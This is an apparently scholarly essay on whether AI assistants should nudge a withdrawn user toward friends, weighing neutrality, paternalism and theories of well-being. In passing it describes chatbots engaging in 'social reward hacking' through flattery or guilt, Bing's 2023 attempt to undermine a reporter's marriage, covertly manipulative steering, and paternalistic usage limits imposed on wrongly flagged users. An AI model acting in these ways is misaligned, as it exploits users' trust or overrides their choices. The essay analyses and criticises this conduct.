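A more serious weakness of neutrality of justification is that it permits too much. Patten gives the example of a government that establishes the majority religion purely to strengthen its own authority. The legislators don't judge whether the religion is true or valuable, so their reasons count as neutral, but the policy plainly isn't. Similarly, a developer could have its assistant promise Martin that it will always be there, just to keep him subscribed. This would also count as neutral, because the developer has no opinion about how he should live.

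One remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for governments, is to forbid promoting one way of life over another as a means to a neutral goal. This would stop a developer from promoting a life centred on AI to raise its revenue. But a company can also keep customers by making them feel guilty about leaving, which doesn't promote any way of life. A neutral default therefore needs a separate rule against exploitation.

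In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) propose conditions for appropriate relationships between users and AI assistants, which could serve as such a rule. They start from values people look for in good human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. From these they identify four kinds of relationship that developers should guard against: those in which an assistant harms users emotionally or physically, limits their opportunities for personal development, exploits their emotional dependence, or makes them depend on it in practical ways without an adequate commitment to their needs.

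These can be read as minimum conditions that leave the rest to users. A developer that met them could not use Martin's attachment to keep him talking, or encourage him to organise his life around a service it might withdraw at short notice. But it would not have to care whether he spent his evenings with friends or with books.

The condition about personal development fits least well with neutrality. Someone who thinks people grow by dealing with friends who disagree with them will conclude that an assistant that always agrees with Martin is holding him back, while a hermit may think Martin would grow more by being alone. The conditions on harm, exploitation and practical dependence depend much less on agreement about how to live, since both sociable and solitary people have reason to want those protections.

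## The argument for promoting users' well-being

People who want an assistant to do more than avoid harm have to defend two claims. The first is that human relationships make a life better in ways that talking to an AI does not. The second is that an assistant may act on this without being asked. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. For example, a waiter may be quite sure that a customer would live longer without dessert, but it still isn't the waiter's place to say so.

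### What relationships add to a life

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives pleasure and friendship as examples, and names hedonist, desire and objective list theories as the three standard kinds. The theories give different reasons for valuing Martin's friendships, so they also differ on whether an AI could replace his friends.

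Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant and free of suffering. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) presents the argument that it is hard to see how something could affect a person's well-being if that person never experiences it. For a hedonist, Martin's friends matter because of how they make him feel, now and later. On this view, he would lose nothing if an assistant kept him just as happy for the rest of his life. Research can test whether one would, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The French adults who talked to AI about personal matters for a month were in a lower mood at the end than the control group.

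Many people reject hedonism because of a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine gives people any experiences they like while their bodies lie idle. A hedonist has to accept that a pleasant enough life in the machine would be better than a real one. The Happier Lives Institute suggests imagining that the person offered the machine is the last person alive, so that duties to others don't affect the answer. Most people still dislike the idea, mainly because they want to do things and not just seem to do them.

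That reaction leads to desire theories, in which a life goes well when people actually get what they want, whether or not they feel satisfied. Suppose a woman wants somebody to care about her and has spent a year writing to a chatbot that she thinks is a man. She is happy, but she has not got what she wanted. Somebody who wants to talk about a novel at midnight, and doesn't mind whether he talks to a human, can get what he wants from a chatbot. On these theories, AI company can replace human company for some purposes, depending on what the user wants.

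Martin does not seem to want his friends at the moment, so a simple desire theory gives no reason to think he would be better off with them. But many desire theorists count only what people would want if they were well informed. So Martin's friends may still be good for him if he has forgotten how much he missed them the last time he went without them.

Objective list theorists believe that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) gives meaningful relationships, personal autonomy, accomplishments and understanding as typical items. If relationships belong on the list, Martin's life lacks something without them even if he is content. This doesn't mean everybody needs more company, because a hermit may gain more in understanding than he loses in friendship, and the list doesn't specify how much each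 item matters. Autonomy is also on the list, so even a theorist who is certain that friendship is good has a reason not to push people toward each other.

On hedonist, desire and objective list theories alike, close relationships are good for most people, because most people want and enjoy them. The theories differ on people who are content alone and people whom an AI keeps as happy as friends would. Only an objective list theory gives a firm reason to think these people are missing something. A developer who wanted to encourage even contented users to see other people would therefore be relying on a claim that hedonists and many desire theorists reject. Helping an unhappy user who wants friends doesn't depend on that claim.

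### Whether an AI could be a friend

People who doubt that an AI can be a friend usually argue that it does not care about the user. Some philosophers reply that people love many things that do not love them back. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) think this reply overlooks a problem on the human side. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, know and welcome this mutual care, and share some part of their lives. A person cannot care about an AI's good for its own sake, they argue, because an AI has no good of its own.

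Lott and Hasselberger compare a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But sand is bad for the car only because people want to drive it. A camel's heart and lungs keep the camel alive, and its health matters to it whether or not anyone wants to ride it. A collector may love an old car for its lines or its history, but he would sound confused if he said he changed the oil for the car's sake. Lott and Hasselberger class chatbots with cars, as tools people built for their own purposes.

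Unlike cars, chatbots talk as if they had hopes and troubles. Lott and Hasselberger answer this with an invented chatbot called Lamentbot, which therapists use to practise responding to despair. Lamentbot works well when the character it presents is miserable. Someone who wanted to cheer it up would be concerned about the character, much as a reader worries about someone in a novel, rather than about what is good for the software.

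The argument is persuasive about tools, but it applies to AI systems only if they are nothing more than tools. Lott and Hasselberger limit it to existing systems, and Laukkonen and colleagues leave open whether some AI could have interests that matter morally. Even if Martin's evenings with the assistant are not friendship, they can still be pleasant and useful, as an evening with a novel is. But he misses the chance to look after somebody, which fits the finding from Hong Kong that lonely people became less isolated after learning to support others by telephone.

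### Loneliness as a signal

The psychologist Paul Bloom raises a more practical worry in Eagleman's *Will AI cure loneliness?* (2025), a podcast interview. He compares loneliness to hunger because it is unpleasant but useful, driving people to seek company and work at keeping it. Someone who sees a friend's attention wander learns to tell a shorter story, and a teenager who flirts badly gets better at it. If an assistant responds to every story as if it were fascinating, users don't feel this discomfort or learn from it.

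David Eagleman, the neuroscientist who interviewed Bloom, thought developers could build assistants that object when a user is being inconsiderate, so that shy people could practise on them. Bloom agreed this would help but wondered whether people would choose such assistants, or ever leave them for real people. Cheng and colleagues' experiments give his doubt some support, since participants preferred the flattering replies that left them less willing to make up after a quarrel.

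If AI only dulled the signal of loneliness, its users should see less of other people but feel no lonelier. The French participants did see less of their friends and family, but they felt lonelier than the control group. Perhaps a chat with an AI relieves loneliness long enough to keep someone from calling a friend, and the feeling returns when it is too late to call. That would fit both the French result and the short-lived relief in De Freitas's experiments, though no study has tested this directly.

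Loneliness is useful as a signal only to people who can act on it. Bloom accepts this, and thinks it would be monstrous to deny a chatbot to an eighty-year-old in an institution who has dementia and no visitors. He compares AI company to opiates, which doctors give freely to people in pain at the end of life but not to a seventeen-year-old with a sore back. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he adds that a chatbot's dangers should be compared with those of talking to a therapist, a mother or a best friend, who also sometimes make things worse.

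Bloom had earlier helped to write a more favourable account, *In praise of empathic AI*. In it, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) leave aside whether AI can feel empathy and consider how its expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. They cite a study in which health professionals compared answers to patients on an internet forum and rated ChatGPT's bedside manner above that of doctors. In their informal tests, ChatGPT did not become less sympathetic over time, as people do, or favour one ethnic or religious group over another. Somebody whose relatives are exhausted, or who belongs to a group that others treat coldly, might get more kindness from an assistant than from anyone nearby.

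But the professionals who rated those answers were not the patients, and a reply can look kind to an onlooker without comforting the person who receives it. Inzlicht and colleagues concede that people may feel most cared for when somebody has chosen to make an effort for them in particular. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that this is because people use human empathy to judge how close a relationship is and what they can expect from it later. If a friend sits up with Martin until two in the morning, Martin learns that the friend would probably do it again. An assistant would do this for anybody, so he can't learn from its patience where he stands with anyone.

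Inzlicht and colleagues also warned that people might get used to tireless sympathy and find human sympathy disappointing. Ibrahim and colleagues later found something close to this among people who had just used a flattering chatbot. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* goes further, predicting that people will stop both seeking and giving empathy. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people became more willing to confide in an AI after doing so, which fits the prediction about seeking empathy, but the claim about giving it is still a prediction.

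The first claim therefore holds for most people. Friends need things from each other and choose each other in a way no current assistant can match. Comfort from an AI still has value, especially for people with nobody else. These points don't settle whether an assistant should bring up Martin's friends when he has not asked.

### Acting on a view of the good life

The best-known argument for acting on such judgments comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that governments may promote good ways of living and discourage bad ones. This view, called perfectionism, is the main rival to liberal neutrality. Raz cared as much about autonomy as his opponents did, and described it as being part author of one's own life. But he thought autonomy was valuable only when people used it to pursue something worthwhile, so a government need not protect worthless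 options for the sake of choice.

Autonomy in Raz's sense requires a decent range of options. He imagined a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there, with enough food but nothing important to decide, only when to eat and sleep. Friendships are options that people can lose through neglect. If Martin ignores his friends for two years, he may not be able to get them back when he wants them, so an assistant that offered to help him write a short message would keep a choice open for him.

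Raz's theory also limits what an assistant may do. He believed that there are many good ways to live and that nobody can combine them all, so his view gives no reason to push someone who is happy reading novels to join a choir. He opposed coercing people for their own good in most cases, and he believed that manipulation also damages autonomy. A government that follows Raz should mostly persuade people and make good options available. Quong and other supporters of neutrality object even to that. Raz was also writing about governments, which voters can remove, rather than AI assistants, which they can't.

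### When help becomes paternalism

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who defended neutrality) defines paternalism more strictly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. He requires that the act interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and that the only motive be a belief that it will be good for them. Under this definition, a developer that limits Martin's evenings because it fears a lawsuit is not being paternalistic, though it may be treating him badly.

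Interference is the hardest condition to apply. Dworkin's clear cases include threats, lies, imposed requirements and withholding information that the person has a right to. A suggestion to call a friend is none of these, so it may not be paternalism by this definition. *Paternalism* (Grill, 2012) also defines a milder kind, libertarian paternalism, which covers slightly altering how people face a choice to do them good. A suggestion to Martin is paternalistic in this milder sense.

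The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism, and an example from John Stuart Mill shows the difference. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody present speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, and let him go if he does. A hard paternalist might hold him back even if he knows. According to Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, the soft view is that restricting people's conduct for their own good can be justified only when they did not choose that conduct in a substantially voluntary way.

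It also matters whether someone interferes with a person's means or ends. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience but forgets her seat belt, making her wear it serves her own end. But making a motorcyclist wear a helmet overrides his end if he would rather feel the wind in his hair than be safer. Similarly, reminding Martin about his friends concerns his means if he wants close friends and is losing them through neglect, but would question his ends if he has decided that he wants a quieter life.

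The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein designed nudges to influence how people pursue their goals, not which goals they have. Their book *Nudge* (2008) aims to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This test works well for pensions, because most people who forget to enrol are later glad that their employer enrolled them. It is harder to apply to Martin, who has judged only that he feels better without his friends. A suggestion passes the test if he would welcome it, but the assistant does not yet know whether he would.

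The table applies these distinctions to the six replies, assuming that Martin has agreed to nothing in advance.

| Reply | Does it interfere with his liberty or autonomy? | Does it concern his means or his ends? | What kind of influence is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepen the bond | Yes, if it exploits his attachment | Neither, if the aim is to keep him subscribed | Manipulation for profit |
| Answer without comment | No | Neither | No deliberate steering |
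| Ask what he wants | No | It finds out his ends | A check on whether he has chosen this |
| Give information | No, if accurate and balanced | Means | Help with an informed choice |
| Suggest contacting a friend | Barely | Means if he wants company, ends if he does not | A nudge |
| Limit use | Yes | Ends, unless he wants to cut down | Hard paternalism, if his choice is voluntary |

Depression might make Martin's withdrawal less than voluntary, and a defender of limits could then claim to be a soft paternalist. But a soft paternalist may interfere only long enough to find out whether a choice is voluntary. If Martin is cut off until he has seen somebody, the interference lasts until he obeys, even if he explains lucidly why he would rather not. Asking him would reveal more about whether his choice is voluntary, and would barely restrict his freedom.

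### Three recent proposals

Several groups of researchers have proposed that developers aim for users' long-term well-being, and all have had to deal with the charge of paternalism. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that giving users what they want is difficult because months of conversation can change their preferences, which developers usually treat as fixed. They propose socioaffective alignment, which means fitting an AI to a person's goals while accounting for how the person and the AI influence each other.

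The researchers' main concern is "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well by defeating the purpose of the score, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean. A social version would be a chatbot that keeps conversations long, or its ratings high, by flattering people or making them feel guilty about leaving. They point out that this can happen without anyone intending it, if training rewards whatever keeps people talking.

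Kirk and colleagues identify three dilemmas: whether to serve a user's present or future self, how people can keep their choices their own when an AI shapes their preferences, and how to balance AI companionship with human connection. They leave the third unresolved. They do not discuss paternalism by name, but they suggest that an assistant could give evidence and honest arguments for a change of habit if the user wants that, and that developers could make AI help harder to get so that people keep their skills. Restricting help in this way is more than a nudge because it makes one option harder to choose, and it would need the user's agreement to fall outside Dworkin's definition of paternalism.

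*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, makes a broader argument. It argues that AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, as psychology once concentrated on illness, and that developers should also try to help people flourish. It compares a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, who is expected to use judgment as well as follow instructions, though the client still makes the final decision.

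Laukkonen and colleagues say this could turn into paternalism if a system has hidden values, pushes people toward a few approved ways of life and calls the result benevolent. They distinguish guidance that users have authorised from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. Users might choose an assistant that develops their character or one that simply follows instructions. But the paper leaves open when an assistant may resist what a user says they want for the sake of how their life goes later.

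*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most concrete proposal, which is that each provider should offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being, and let users decide whether to turn it on. In that mode, users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

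Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking whether somebody is interested in her. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true, but after the tenth time it may be helping her avoid an honest look at the relationship. A system that learns only from ratings of single replies will never detect this. They therefore want developers to measure regret and progress toward goals days or weeks later, with the user's permission. In the well-being mode, an assistant that noticed repeated requests for reassurance could point out the pattern and ask whether she wanted a different kind of help.

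They list "avoid paternalism" among their principles and rely on choice and openness to achieve it. They also admit that this isn't a complete answer, because labels and defaults steer people too. For example, labeling one button "well-being" and another "standard" gives users a hint about which to choose.

Consent is a good answer to the charge of paternalism when the user has given it. If Martin had turned on a coach in January and asked it to stop him drifting away from his friends, it could be quite blunt with him in June. But Martin, like most users, has kept the default, which Anderson and colleagues explicitly do not ask providers to change. People who are withdrawing may also be among the least likely to look for a mode that would challenge them. The proposals are therefore more useful for designing what an assistant does after a user agrees than for deciding what it should do before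 then.

### Manipulation and disrespect

Critics of nudges object that they can work by bypassing people's reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein's own list of nudges ranges from satnavs and reminders to subliminal messages about healthy food. A driver can see the route a satnav recommends and ignore it, but people can't argue with a message they didn't notice. An assistant could influence Martin in either way. It could ask whether he would like to write to one of the two old friends he mentioned in March, or it could become slightly duller every evening after nine so that he leaves to find other company.

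A useful test is whether the user would still accept the influence after hearing it explained. Martin can hear why the assistant brought up his friends and still find the suggestion reasonable. He would be annoyed to learn that the assistant was being dull on purpose, and the tactic would probably stop working. Telling him that his friends must be hurt would also fail the test, because the assistant doesn't know whether they are. The objection therefore doesn't rule out open suggestions, though training makes openness harder to guarantee. A model rewarded for its users' sociability might learn to sound warmer whenever they mention a friend. Developers would have to look for such habits and publish what they found.

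A separate objection is that even an honest suggestion can be disrespectful. Many followers of Immanuel Kant hold that overriding an adult's decision, even a mistaken one, treats that person as a means to their own good. On this view, it would be wrong to limit Martin's use of the assistant for his own good, but a suggestion leaves the decision with him. It may still imply that he hasn't thought about his own life, and software hasn't earned the right to imply that, as an old friend has. Much depends on how the assistant asks and how often, because a question that shows interest in Martin's reasons when asked once treats him as a problem to be managed when repeated every Friday.

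People who care about well-being have their own reason to avoid overriding users' choices. If making one's own decisions is part of a good life, as Mill and most objective list theorists believe, an assistant that overrides a user for his own good also does him some harm. The uncertain gain in companionship would have to be large enough to outweigh that certain harm.

### What users would want on reflection

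Defenders of steering often appeal to reflective endorsement, or what a person would approve of after careful, informed thought. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for example, may also want to be someone who doesn't want one. Kirk and colleagues use a version of this standard when they propose helping users notice patterns in their relationships with AI that they would not endorse if aware of them.

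However, an assistant cannot ask the reflective Martin what he thinks. It has to guess, and it can easily substitute its own ideal. It might reason that a well-informed person values friendship, that Martin does not currently value his friends, and that he is therefore not well informed. No answer Martin gave could count against this reasoning. *Internal and External Paternalism (2022)* raises the question of who has authority over a person's "true or ideal self", and whether the person could come to recognise that authority by thinking it over. If reasons could not persuade Martin to accept the ideal, it is hard to see why it is his.

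Users' later approval is limited evidence that an assistant's encouragement was good for them. If an assistant encourages a thousand users to go out more and most later say they are glad, they may have discovered something about themselves, or they may have adopted the assistant's values along with the habit. Many users might also say they were glad if an assistant had drawn them into long private conversations. Regret is still worth measuring, as Anderson and colleagues propose, because widespread regret would be a bad sign whether or not the assistant had changed users' values.

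A similar difficulty affects the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Laukkonen and colleagues distance themselves from this proposal because they don't assume that people's ideas of a good life would converge if they reflected. Even one person's ideas might not converge. Martin could want his friends back on Monday and prefer his books on Thursday, after thinking equally carefully both times.

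Reflective endorsement is a better guide to what an assistant should avoid than to which goals it should pursue. A developer can be fairly confident that Martin would object, on reflection, to an assistant that played on his fear of being alone, but much less confident about how many friends he would want. When the assistant needs a goal, Martin's own statements are better evidence than a guess about what he would say on reflection.

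### How often the assistant would be wrong

Mill's complaint that outsiders know too little about a person's affairs is a version of the "best judge" argument that Pope lists in his work on hard paternalism. The earlier example of 600 users showed that even a fairly accurate assistant would often misjudge who is lonely. A larger example, also with invented numbers, shows the consequences of such mistakes.

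Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, and 5% of them, or 50,000, are isolated and don't want to be. A detector scans all users' conversations and catches 80% of this group, or 40,000 people, leaving the other 10,000 without help. It also wrongly flags 10% of the remaining 950,000 users, or 95,000 people. Only about 30% of the 135,000 people it flags are unwillingly isolated, because users outside this group far outnumber those in it.

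Whether 30% is good enough depends on what happens to the people the detector flags. Suppose the assistant asks each of them once whether they see other people as much as they would like. For every isolated person who gets the question, about 2.4 others get it needlessly. The question is worth asking if its average benefit to an isolated person is more than 2.4 times its average harm to someone who didn't need it. That seems likely, since most people who didn't need it would lose a few seconds and perhaps feel briefly irritated.

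The answers also correct the detector's mistakes. If 75% of the isolated people and 5% of the others say they would like more company, that is 30,000 isolated people and 4,750 others. About 86% of those who say yes are then unwillingly isolated, and the rest have still said they want more company. An offer to help them write to a friend passes Thaler and Sunstein's test because it serves a goal they have just stated.

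The question is no longer mild if the assistant keeps asking it. If the detector ran every week and its errors were independent, it would within ten weeks wrongly flag about 65% of the people who are not isolated. A developer would need to limit how often the assistant asks.

If the assistant instead limited the use of everyone it flagged until they had seen another person, it would restrict 95,000 people unnecessarily, including some who rely on it for work and some who had just seen friends. The 40,000 it flagged correctly might not benefit either, because they would lose the company they have before finding any other. Even a much better detector, which wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, would restrict 9,500 people by mistake, or nearly one in five of those it flagged. People who get an unnecessary question can correct the error by answering it, but people under a restriction would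 need a way to appeal. Whoever heard the appeal would then have to ask them what the assistant could have asked before restricting them.

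## Reasons to encourage human contact that do not rest on a view of the good life

A developer who accepts neutrality can still have reasons to encourage human contact that don't depend on a sociable life being better than a solitary one. Almost everybody needs other people to carry out their plans, whatever those plans are. An assistant may have a duty to make up for human contact that its users have lost because of it. A user who withdraws from other people also affects them, and a company should not profit by exploiting people's attachment. These reasons support very different amounts of encouragement.

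### Connection as an all-purpose good

Rawls thought a government could stay neutral between ways of life and still distribute what he called primary goods, such as liberties, income and the social conditions for self-respect. People who disagree about how to live can agree on these goods because they are useful in nearly any way of life. The political philosopher Cordelli argues in *Justice as Fairness and Relational Resources* that the list should also include what people get from relationships.

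One example is trust. A single parent who has to spend a week abroad with a sick relative needs somebody to look after a four-year-old. That person must be competent, share the parent's idea of good care, and carry on when it becomes inconvenient. The parent could hire a competent stranger, but people usually come to trust someone this much only after knowing them for a long time. Cordelli also includes emotional support, the favours friends owe each other, and the encouragement that keeps people going when a project is going badly. Martin may want only quiet evenings with his books, but he will still need somebody to collect him from hospital after an operation.

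One objection is that hermits don't want these goods. Cordelli replies that freedom of movement is a primary good even though a cloistered nun has little use for it. Brake (2012), in *Minimal Marriage Revisited*, gives a similar answer about "super-singles", people who want no caring relationships at all. She argues that primary goods are things almost everyone needs, so there can be a few exceptions. There may also be fewer exceptions than there seem to be. *Social needs are a human right* (Oxford University Press, 2020) mentions Richard Proenneke, who lived alone in Alaska for nearly thirty years, as someone who thrived without company, but he too had friends or companions.

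The comparison with the nun is a good reason to keep relationships available, since she loses nothing by being free to leave, but not to press people to pursue them, since nobody would tell her to travel more. Both philosophers accept this limit. Cordelli wants society to distribute opportunities for relationships rather than relationships themselves, because nobody should be forced into one. Brake thinks the state may protect caring relationships and make them easier, but should not pressure people to stay in them, since some are abusive.

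A right to company gives little reason to encourage contact for people who can find it themselves. Brownlee, in *A Human Right against Social Deprivation*, defends a right to minimally supportive human contact, which prisoners in solitary confinement lack and which others must provide for people who cannot get it themselves. Brownlee does not defend a right against isolation, because monks and explorers can reasonably choose it, and sees little need to intervene when people can meet their own social needs. Valentini, in *What's Wrong with Being Lonely?*, imagines a woman much like Martin, Gertraud, who is thirty, has a good job and no friends, and wants to be left alone. Valentini finds no injustice in her situation, and argues that even unwanted loneliness mostly calls for kindness, unless it has a cause such as racial prejudice.

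Two complications favour somewhat more encouragement. First, Brownlee repeats a warning from the political theorist Brian Barry that withdrawal from hostile surroundings may be voluntary only in name. If Martin stopped answering his friends because they mocked him, he chose solitude over bad company and might have preferred good company to either. Second, friendships, unlike the freedom to vote, often don't survive years of disuse. Collins explains in a review of Brownlee's later book, *Being Sure of Each Other*, that Brownlee thinks willing recluses suffer no violation of their rights as long as they keep their social abilities. But people usually need some connections to maintain those abilities.

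Collins also recognises that insisting on actual connections invites charges of perfectionism and paternalism. A neutral developer should therefore limit an assistant to making contact easier. It could offer to help Martin write to a friend, or mention once that friendships are easier to keep than to restart. It could do more for a user who wants company and can't find any, for example by looking for a local group. But it should be careful about singling people out. Valentini objects that a government trying to find friends for unpopular citizens would first have to officially identify them as unpopular. An assistant that made its offer only to users it had classified as friendless would insult some of them in the same way.

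### Correcting a product's own effects

A developer whose assistant reduces people's contact with others without their agreement might owe them a remedy, even if the developer has no opinion about how much company anyone should have. Similarly, a builder who knocks down a neighbour's fence owes the neighbour a new one, even if the builder sees no value in fences. The premise that assistants reduce contact rests mainly on the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI saw others slightly more often.

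A developer needs a baseline to decide whether users have lost anything. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) use two baselines, a world without the AI and a world with a more responsibly designed one. They count a person as harmed if that person is worse off overall than they would have been in either world.

A user who sees friends a little less but finishes work much sooner may be better off overall than with no assistant, so the developer may owe them nothing. But if the developer could build an equally useful assistant that displaced less human contact, users might have a complaint even if they were glad to have the present one. This complaint assumes that more contact makes the design better, which is not true for a contented recluse. A neutral developer cannot decide for users whether more contact would be better, but it can ask them whether they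 have lost contact they miss.

The baseline without AI is also harder to observe than it appears from the trial, because participants gave up their assistants while nearly everyone around them kept using one. If Martin's colleagues now ask an assistant instead of ringing him, he cannot get those calls back by changing his own habits.

Cars and television pose a harder problem for the idea that companies have a duty to compensate when their products reduce human contact. Cars let people live far from their friends and shop where nobody knows them, and television gave them a reason to stay home. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam blamed both for part of the decline in American social life. Yet nobody expects a television to suggest phoning a friend. Either manufacturers have neglected this duty for seventy years, or reducing contact does not by itself create one.

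The second answer is more plausible. People who buy a television know that it will take up some of their evenings, and they accept that. But people who use an assistant for help with a spreadsheet don't expect to end up with less company, and a conversation that never took place is hard to notice. The developer's clearest obligation is therefore to inform them of this risk. An assistant, unlike a car, can easily give that information to the people it concerns.

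Any further correction should go to people who miss the contact, restore roughly what they lost and then stop. An obligation to make up for lost contact gives the developer no reason to make users more sociable than they would have been without the product. If Martin had lost conversation with colleagues, suggesting that he write to old friends would not restore it. A better remedy would be a setting he could turn on so that, when he asks about an office procedure, the assistant reminds him that a colleague may know the answer. The case for any correction would mostly disappear if other researchers could not reproduce the trial's result.

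### The interests of other people

*Living with AI Companions* points out that when someone turns from family and friends to an AI companion, those people lose company and support too. Even if users are willing to give up contact themselves, they cannot accept that loss on behalf of others. The study measured how much time users spent with others, not how their friends fared, so the loss to friends is a reasonable inference rather than a finding. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, one participant felt less able to comfort other people after getting used to constant validation from an AI, which hints at another way users' friends might lose support.

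Developers can easily overlook such people because they design for the user. In a small, speculative study, *Futuring Social Assemblages*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 24 online graduate students to imagine AI in their social lives. The students worried that it would weaken the connections it was supposed to support. They also worried about people who would be affected by it but had no control over it. Wang and colleagues want designers to consider relationships as well as individual users.

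Some of these interests belong to particular people. Symons and Sanwoolu, in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, accept that AI may relieve some loneliness. They distinguish the benefits people could get without a particular relationship, such as a feeling of companionship, from the obligations that partly constitute that relationship. A parent whose daughter forgets her lunch may take food to her rather than share it among all the hungry children at the school, because the parent has a special obligation to her. Symons and Sanwoolu use such cases to argue that an AI cannot be a parent or a close friend.

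The same reasoning applies to what Martin owes his friends. If one of them is ill, an assistant might cheer the friend up, but it cannot make the visit the friend hoped for from Martin. Philosophers disagree about where such obligations come from. *Personal Relationship Goods* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the view that everyone has a duty to protect the vulnerable, and that friends are unusually vulnerable to each other. On that view, a friend who belittled Martin has a weaker claim on him than one who has come to depend on him.

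Other people who want company, even those who hardly know Martin, also have an interest in whether he joins in, because social groups need enough members. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the game theorist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter popularised a general model of this in the 1970s. *Incentives and Collective Behavior* repeats two of Schelling's examples, volleyball games and seminars, where people come only if they expect enough others to come.

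Suppose twelve people meet every Thursday. Three of them come only if they expect at least ten others, four if they expect at least seven, and five if they expect at least five. Each person assumes that attendance will be the same as the week before. If one of the five least demanding members starts spending Thursdays with an assistant, the remaining eleven still have ten companions each, and the group carries on. If a second does the same, it falls apart:

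| Week | People who come | Others each person meets | Who stops coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | The three who want at least ten others |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | The four who want at least seven |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | The three who want at least five |
| 4 | 0 | – | – |

The second person may have hardly cared about the evening they gave up, but ten others lost one they wanted. The collapse depends on the invented numbers, and the group would have survived both departures if its three most demanding members had been content with nine others. Real groups also recruit new members or move to a smaller table, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI has broken up any. More company is also not always better for everyone. Symons and Sanwoolu mention a well-known puzzle about a bar that is pleasant only if neither too many nor too few people go. On a crowded night, somebody who stays at home makes the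 bar more pleasant for the others.

Encouraging contact for these reasons is not paternalistic, because it is not done for the user's own good. An assistant that mentions Martin's friends for their sake is no more paternalistic than a neighbour who asks him to turn his music down. The assistant also does not have to favour sociable lives, since it can treat the wish for company as one preference among many.

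A reason can avoid paternalism and still be a bad reason to steer someone. Martin believes the assistant is working for him, and it would betray his trust if it secretly tried to get him to go out on Thursdays for other people's benefit. People who like being alone also have no general duty to keep others company. In Patten's example of the public field, cricketers who are too few to form a team have not been treated unfairly, and nobody would force softball players to join them. Friends have stronger claims on each other, but these also have limits. Valentini thinks friends can have a right to each other's care, but that nobody may enforce it with threats or penalties.

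Other people's interests are therefore a reason for the assistant to mention those people openly. It could ask Martin whether his friends know why he has gone quiet, and drop the subject if he doesn't want to discuss it. When he asks for advice about a friendship, it should consider the friend's side as well as his. The wider interest in keeping groups going is a better reason to help people organise a Thursday evening than to press reluctant people to attend.

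### Not exploiting attachment

People who are attached to something are easier to influence, and a company that uses this to get more time or money from them takes unfair advantage. Even a neutral default must include a ban on this, covering general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. In a survey by Kirk and colleagues, 68% of British adults who had used AI for company or emotional support used general-purpose systems for it, and only 5% used systems designed for companionship.

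Knox and colleagues describe clinging in a chatbot as frequent anxious messages, distress when the user spends time offline, and hostility to other relationships. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a married reporter that he and his wife did not love each other. Some companion apps also try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The ban also covers flattery meant to keep people coming back. An assistant that congratulated Martin on being rid of his friends, because users like to hear that they are right, would exploit him as much as one that acted jealous.

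However, an assistant can avoid all of this without mentioning Martin's friends. A barman must not secretly make the drinks stronger to keep customers at the bar, but he has no duty to send them home to their families. An assistant that answers honestly and lets Martin leave when he likes has met the corresponding duty, even if Martin talks to nobody else all week.

Critics may think this demands too little, since people also become attached to chatbots that use no such tactics. Knox and colleagues discuss "unconditional amiability", in which a chatbot acts as if it likes the user whatever the user does. This differs from flattery because the chatbot can still correct mistakes. They hypothesize that it could make people less tolerant of friction with others. A company that offers such a chatbot profits from attachment, as the owner of a popular café does. This becomes exploitation when the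 company uses the attachment to get something the user would otherwise refuse, or hides a risk that the attachment creates.

One risk of relying on a chatbot for company is that it may change or disappear. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it removed the older GPT-4o from its main interface, and some users mourned the loss. A developer that lets people rely on a chatbot this way should therefore warn them of the risk. The warning gives users a reason to have other people to turn to, without telling them to do so.

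### What the four arguments permit in Martin's case

The table shows whether an otherwise neutral developer could give each reply while relying on only one of the arguments, assuming Martin has not asked for help with his friendships.

| Reply | All-purpose good | Correction | Other people's interests | No exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepen the bond | No | No | No | No |
| Answer without comment | Yes | Only if the assistant has not cost him contact he misses | Yes | Yes |
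| Ask what he wants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give information | Yes, if balanced | Yes, if balanced | Yes, if balanced | Yes, if balanced |
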